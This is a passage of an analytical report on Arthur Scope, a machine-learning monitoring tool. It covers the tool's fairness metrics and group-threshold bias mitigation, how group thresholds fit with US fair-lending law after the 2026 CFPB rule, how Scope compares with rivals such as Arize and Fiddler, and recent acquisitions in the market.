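The dashboard offers accuracy and the true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates, according to Arthur's *Fairness Metrics*. The user picks a baseline group and decides how large a difference from it is acceptable. A green check means every group is within that limit. These metrics apply only to classifiers and require ground truth.

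That is a serious problem in lending, where outcomes are known only for approved applicants. If the lender follows the model's predictions, every inference with ground truth has a positive prediction. The measured true positive rate is then 1 for every group, however many good applicants the lender rejected. The measured false positive rate is also 1 for any group with at least one default. In the 40% example, group A's true positive rate would appear as 1 instead of 0.8, and the dashboard would show the two groups as equal.

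The lender could get some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of people the model would reject, although some of those loans would not be repaid. It can compare approval rates without any outcomes. Scope's Python library has a function for demographic parity, but Arthur limits it to models with two classes and to one sensitive attribute at a time.

Looking at one attribute at a time can hide a difference between smaller groups. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the lender approves 60 younger men, 40 younger women, 40 older men and 60 older women. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, younger people and older people, but it is 40% for younger women and 60% for younger men. A customer can get around the limit by creating and monitoring a combined attribute with four values. Smaller groups give noisier results. With 40 applicants and a true approval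 rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### The Threshold Mitigator

Scope can also suggest how to reduce a difference between groups. Its Threshold Mitigator changes the score a person needs for approval, without changing the model. It extends a method in fairlearn, an open-source Python library. That method is based on a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

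According to Arthur, the software tries about 1,000 thresholds between 0 and 1 and calculates each group's approval, true positive and false positive rates at each one. The results form a curve for each group. For demographic parity, the curve plots accuracy against the approval rate. By default, the Mitigator picks the most accurate point that meets the chosen standard. Users can also pick another point and see the hypothetical results. Arthur mentions a client that needed a particular approval rate and accepted lower accuracy to get it.

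Suppose a lender using a single threshold of 0.5 approves 50% of men and 30% of women. To approve 40% of each group, it might need thresholds of 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups. With one fixed threshold per group, both rates generally match only where the groups' ROC curves cross. The Hardt method can make them match by choosing randomly between thresholds for some applicants, but Arthur describes only fixed thresholds.

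According to Arthur's *Bias Mitigation*, the tool works only with two-class models and only through Arthur's Python library. The equal opportunity and equalized odds versions also need true outcomes, so missing outcomes for rejected applicants can distort the thresholds as well as what the dashboard shows.

Arthur also published code called *Downstream Fairness* for companies that can't change their thresholds, or that use one model for several purposes with different thresholds. In it, Arthur credits research by Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey and Jessica Dai. The code adjusts the scores using a table of corrections for each group. In the example, a man at 0.56 and a woman at 0.44 hold the same rank within their groups. Moving both to 0.50 would let the lender keep its usual threshold and still approve 40% of each group. Arthur has since archived this code and its own copy of fairlearn on GitHub, which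 makes them read-only.

### Group thresholds and US lending law

The Mitigator is hard to reconcile with Arthur's glossary, which defines disparate treatment as considering a protected trait, such as race or sex, when deciding on a credit card application, and states that lenders may not do this. Under the thresholds above, the lender would approve a woman with a score of 0.50 and reject a man with the same score, so the decision would depend on sex even though the model doesn't use it. Arthur's *Making models more fair* warns that treating groups differently could be illegal. Arthur's example credit model goes further and takes sex and marital status as inputs, which a US lender should not copy.

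Disparate impact occurs when a policy that ignores protected traits still has a disproportionately bad effect on one group, without a legitimate justification. For decades, Regulation B recognized this as a possible violation of ECOA. The April 2026 rule ended that, effective July 21, 2026. The CFPB argues that the law's text doesn't mention effects and that the old approach rested only on congressional reports.

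Fair-housing groups and two companies had already sued in May, arguing that ECOA does permit disparate-impact claims. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that a second lawsuit followed in October. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

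Lenders still have reasons to measure differences between groups. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California legislators have passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement. A court could also overturn the federal rule.

Separate thresholds for each group are most justified when a model's scores are less accurate for one group. If 60% of women with a score of 0.5 repay their loans, but only 50% of men with that score do, a single threshold holds women to a higher standard. Separate thresholds can correct this without retraining the model. But when the scores are equally accurate for both groups, separate thresholds mean rejecting safer applicants in one group and approving riskier ones in the other, some of whom would end up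 with debts they can't repay.

For a US credit card lender, the legal objection outweighs these benefits. ECOA makes an exception for some "special purpose credit programs", which serve people who might otherwise not get credit, but the 2026 rule adds restrictions on those too. The lender could instead use the Mitigator's curves to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing a gap, then look for a model that narrows the gap without using a protected trait to decide on applications. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation* (2025) proposes a method for financial companies that avoids direct use of the protected trait and keeps the model explainable.

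## How Arthur Scope compares with rival tools

A lender choosing a monitoring tool would most like to know which one detects a failing model soonest and gives the fewest false alarms. Nobody appears to have published a test of Scope and a rival on the same data, so buyers must rely on academic surveys, a few user reviews, analysts' lists and the vendors' own documentation.

### Academic surveys

The 2025 literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* covers 136 works and includes a table of more than 40 tools. The table shows whether each tool monitors data, model behavior, infrastructure and responsible use (which includes fairness and explanations), and whether it has alerts, charts and log processing. Arthur has five of the seven marks, missing those for infrastructure monitoring and log processing. IBM Watson and Evidently, an open-source tool, have the same five, and Amazon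 SageMaker has all seven.

In November 2026, largely the same team published a second survey, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues). It lists 60 tools, but not Arthur. The omission is weak evidence against Arthur, because the team read only the first 200 Google results and excluded websites whose terms restrict research use. The team credits Arize, one of Arthur's main rivals, with some of the broadest coverage of any tool.

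The team didn't test any of the tools. Of their 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine include an evaluation in live production. The lack of evidence for Scope is therefore normal for this market.

Naveed and colleagues want future tests to report measures including the delay before a tool detects a problem, the share of its alerts that are correct and the human effort it takes. A lender could run a small test of this kind on its own records. If its credit model started to fail in July of a past year, the lender could replay that year's applications through two tools, releasing each borrower's outcome on the date it became known. It should first set the alert thresholds so that each tool gives about one false alert a month from January to June. Otherwise, the more sensitive tool could look faster just because it gives more alerts.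 The lender could then count the days each tool takes to detect the July change.

### User reviews

G2's *Arthur Reviews* has two reviews from September 2022, both giving five stars out of five. A developer used Arthur's "NLP services" on a project involving German and English. A consultant praises the reliability of "Arthur's models" but calls the product too costly. Neither mentions drift, explanations or fairness. The consultant also credits Arthur with creating predictive models, which Scope doesn't do, so it's unclear whether either reviewer used the product to monitor models.

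PeerSpot, another review site, had no reviews of Arthur in May 2026, when its *Arthur AI vs Fiddler AI comparison* ranked Arthur eighth in model monitoring. Fiddler, a rival from Palo Alto, ranked first with four reviews and an average of 8.0 out of 10. Arthur's "mindshare" was 4.6% and Fiddler's was 19.7%. PeerSpot calculates mindshare from activity on its own pages, so it reflects interest in a product more than satisfaction with it. PeerSpot's *Arize AI vs Arthur AI comparison*, with figures from February 2026, had no reviews of either product. Arthur was not in the top five that PeerSpot published in October.

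Two G2 reviews are too few to show any agreement about Arthur. The most useful complaint on these sites comes from a user quoted by PeerSpot, who found it hard to set the sensitivity of Arize's monitors without "a lot of trial and error". Scope's automatic drift thresholds should reduce that work, but neither G2 reviewer mentions them.

### Analysts and directories

Early analyst coverage was favorable but involved no testing. Arthur said that the research firm Gartner had named it a "Cool Vendor" in 2021 and listed it as a sample vendor for AI governance that year.

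Gartner has since turned to generative AI and agents, the focus of its *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026). The matching page of user ratings, Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, lists 12 products, including Arize but not Arthur or Fiddler. Three of the 12 have one rating each, and the other nine have none. Gartner's definition requires tools for writing, storing and testing prompts. These are no use for conventional models, such as a credit model that reads rows of a table, so a good monitor for such models could fail to qualify.

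Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), by Dion Hinchcliffe, includes Arthur in a directory of 46 vendors of AI governance products. Hinchcliffe states that the report is not a ranked shortlist and rests on public evidence. He also argues that conventional models still need drift monitoring and bias checks, and that a product built for agents can't replace a company's other tools if it ignores those needs. His argument supports the case for monitors like Scope in general, but it isn't evidence of Scope's quality.

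Insurance AI Tools' *Arthur AI for Insurance Model Monitoring and LLM Safety* gives Arthur its most favorable review, calling it the strongest option for insurers that have their own data scientists. However, the website names no author and describes no test. The review also warns that Arthur doesn't produce the documents that insurance regulators expect. G2 lists "Regulatory Reporting" among Arthur's features, but the list looks like a generic template because it also includes text generation and multi-step planning. An insurer should ask Arthur for a sample report before relying on either page.

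### Documented features

Documentation can show that a function exists, but not how well it works. The versions compared also differ in age. Arthur's pages describe a product it no longer sells under that name, and AWS's *Monitoring for performance and bias* has a notice that Amazon keeps it for historical reference. Arize and Fiddler describe products still on sale, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. IBM's *Monitor the model with Watson OpenScale* is undated.

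| Function | Scope | Examples from rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift in one feature | PSI, KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger, chi-squared, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Arize: PSI, KL, Jensen-Shannon, Kolmogorov-Smirnov. SageMaker: KL, Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
| Drift in text and images | Average anomaly score | Arize: distance between average embeddings |
| Explanations | LIME, SHAP | Arize: SHAP or a surrogate model. SageMaker: SHAP. OpenScale: weight of each attribute |
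| Differences between groups | Accuracy, error rates, demographic parity | Fiddler: disparate impact, demographic parity, equal opportunity, group benefit. SageMaker: disparate impact and differences in predictions, acceptances and rejections |
| Bias correction | Suggested thresholds for each group | OpenScale: a "de-biased" second model |

Scope has slightly more drift measures than Arize, but the advantage is small because most of them respond to the same changes. A customer who switches tools can't carry over its thresholds, even for a measure with the same name. Arize documents a Jensen-Shannon distance that runs from 0 to 1, whereas Scope's Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed about 0.69. The usual formula for a distance from 0 to 1 is the square root of the divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms. With that formula, the shift in the mix of employees, self-employed and retired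 applicants that gave 0.0078 in Scope would give about 0.11.

Arize's guidance has weaknesses too. Arize recommends PSI to customers who want fewer false alarms and describes it as less sensitive to sample size. This is good advice for large samples, but PSI is prone to false alarms in small batches, such as those of a lender with 50 applicants a day.

For text and images, Arize and Scope could give different results on the same data. Arize measures how far the average embedding has moved, while Scope scores each item separately. If half of a batch of photographs became darker and the other half brighter, the average might hardly move, but Scope could flag both halves. If every photograph became slightly darker, the average would move, but Scope might flag few of them.

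The tools differ more in how they explain a model's predictions. Scope runs the customer's model on altered inputs, so the customer has to hand over a working copy. According to Arize, its customers can instead calculate SHAP values themselves and upload them, or use a surrogate, which is a second model trained to imitate the first. Uploading SHAP values keeps the model on the customer's systems but leaves the customer to do the computing. A surrogate spares the customer from handing over the model or doing the computing, but its explanations can be wrong wherever it imitates the real model badly.

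Fiddler's tools for comparing groups are better documented than Scope's. Fiddler can combine attributes such as race and sex, while Scope's demographic parity function takes one at a time. Fiddler's "group benefit" divides the number of people a model approves by the number who would repay. If a lender approves 40 people in each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 30 in the second would repay, the group benefits are 0.8 and 1.33. If the groups were the same size, their approval rates would be equal and wouldn't show this difference. Like Scope's error rates, though, group benefit has the flaw of needing outcomes for rejected applicants.

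IBM automates more of the bias correction than Arthur does. Scope suggests thresholds through its Python library and leaves the customer to apply them. IBM's OpenScale creates a second model that runs alongside the original, so staff can preview the altered decisions before they affect anyone. A US lender would still need to check whether the second model uses a protected trait to decide on applications.

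### Arthur's claims of difference

In the December 2020 interview with AlleyWatch, Wenchel said Arthur was preferable because it could monitor models wherever they ran and because its tools went "well beyond what the major cloud providers offer", with more customization of monitoring and alerts.

The first claim is credible because customers send inferences to Scope, so it doesn't matter whose servers produced them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* describes cloud providers' tools as part of their platforms, suited to models on the same infrastructure. But this sets Arthur apart only from the cloud providers. IBM offered OpenScale for private clouds and customers' own premises, and a company can run open-source software such as Evidently wherever it likes.

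The second claim is harder to support. In the 2025 review's table, Arthur has a mark for responsible use and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning doesn't, which partly supports Wenchel. But Azure has the marks for infrastructure and logs that Arthur lacks, and Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI have all seven marks. By 2025, Arthur therefore covered fewer of the table's categories than any of these three cloud tools. Cloud tools may have been weaker when Wenchel made the claim, since the paper the review cites for Clarify, SageMaker's bias and explanation tool, dates from 2021.

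Scope had functions that AWS's page doesn't describe, such as LIME explanations, hotspot search and separate thresholds for each group. Judging whether its monitoring and alerts were easier to customize would require experience with both products, and neither G2 reviewer compares them.

### Prices

Too few prices are public for a comparison. Insurance AI Tools gives "Contact Sales" instead of a price for every Arthur product it lists, and the only user comment is the consultant's complaint about cost. According to AWS Marketplace, Fiddler charges a fixed amount for the contract period, so the bill doesn't grow with daily use, but buyers have to negotiate that amount with the company.

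Evidently's open-source version and the newer Arthur Engine are free, but open-source tools take more staff time to connect to a company's systems. For a lender with one credit model, that may be a few weeks of an engineer's time, while a bank with hundreds of models might save money by paying a vendor.

### Who owns the rivals

In September 2022, SiliconANGLE named the startups Arize and Diveplane as competitors of Arthur. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring companies' computer systems, has since bought Arize. It had agreed by August 2026 to pay $915 million in cash and stock (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*), and it completed the purchase by early October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*).

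Fiddler may be the next rival to be acquired. On November 3, the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler and a smaller startup, Dreadnode. The reported price for both is $495 million, and Fiddler probably accounts for roughly $400 million of that, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). The deal was still pending on November 17, when EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike planned to rename Fiddler's product Falcon Observe.

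Companies are buying smaller suppliers as well. TrueFoundry (2026), which sells infrastructure for running AI, announced in June that it had bought Seldon, the maker of the open-source drift library Alibi Detect. Arthur still appears to be independent. In November 2026, Frontier lists it under its own name, but lists Arize under Dynatrace and the monitoring company TruEra under Snowflake.

The new owners seem to want these companies mainly for their work on AI agents. Deutscher describes Fiddler as a specialist in securing agents, and AWS Marketplace now presents Arize as a platform for building and running them. Both products still support conventional models, so a lender could use either for its credit model today. Before signing a multi-year contract, the lender should ask the vendor to commit to maintaining the drift and fairness functions, and make sure it can export its stored inferences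 if the vendor drops those functions.
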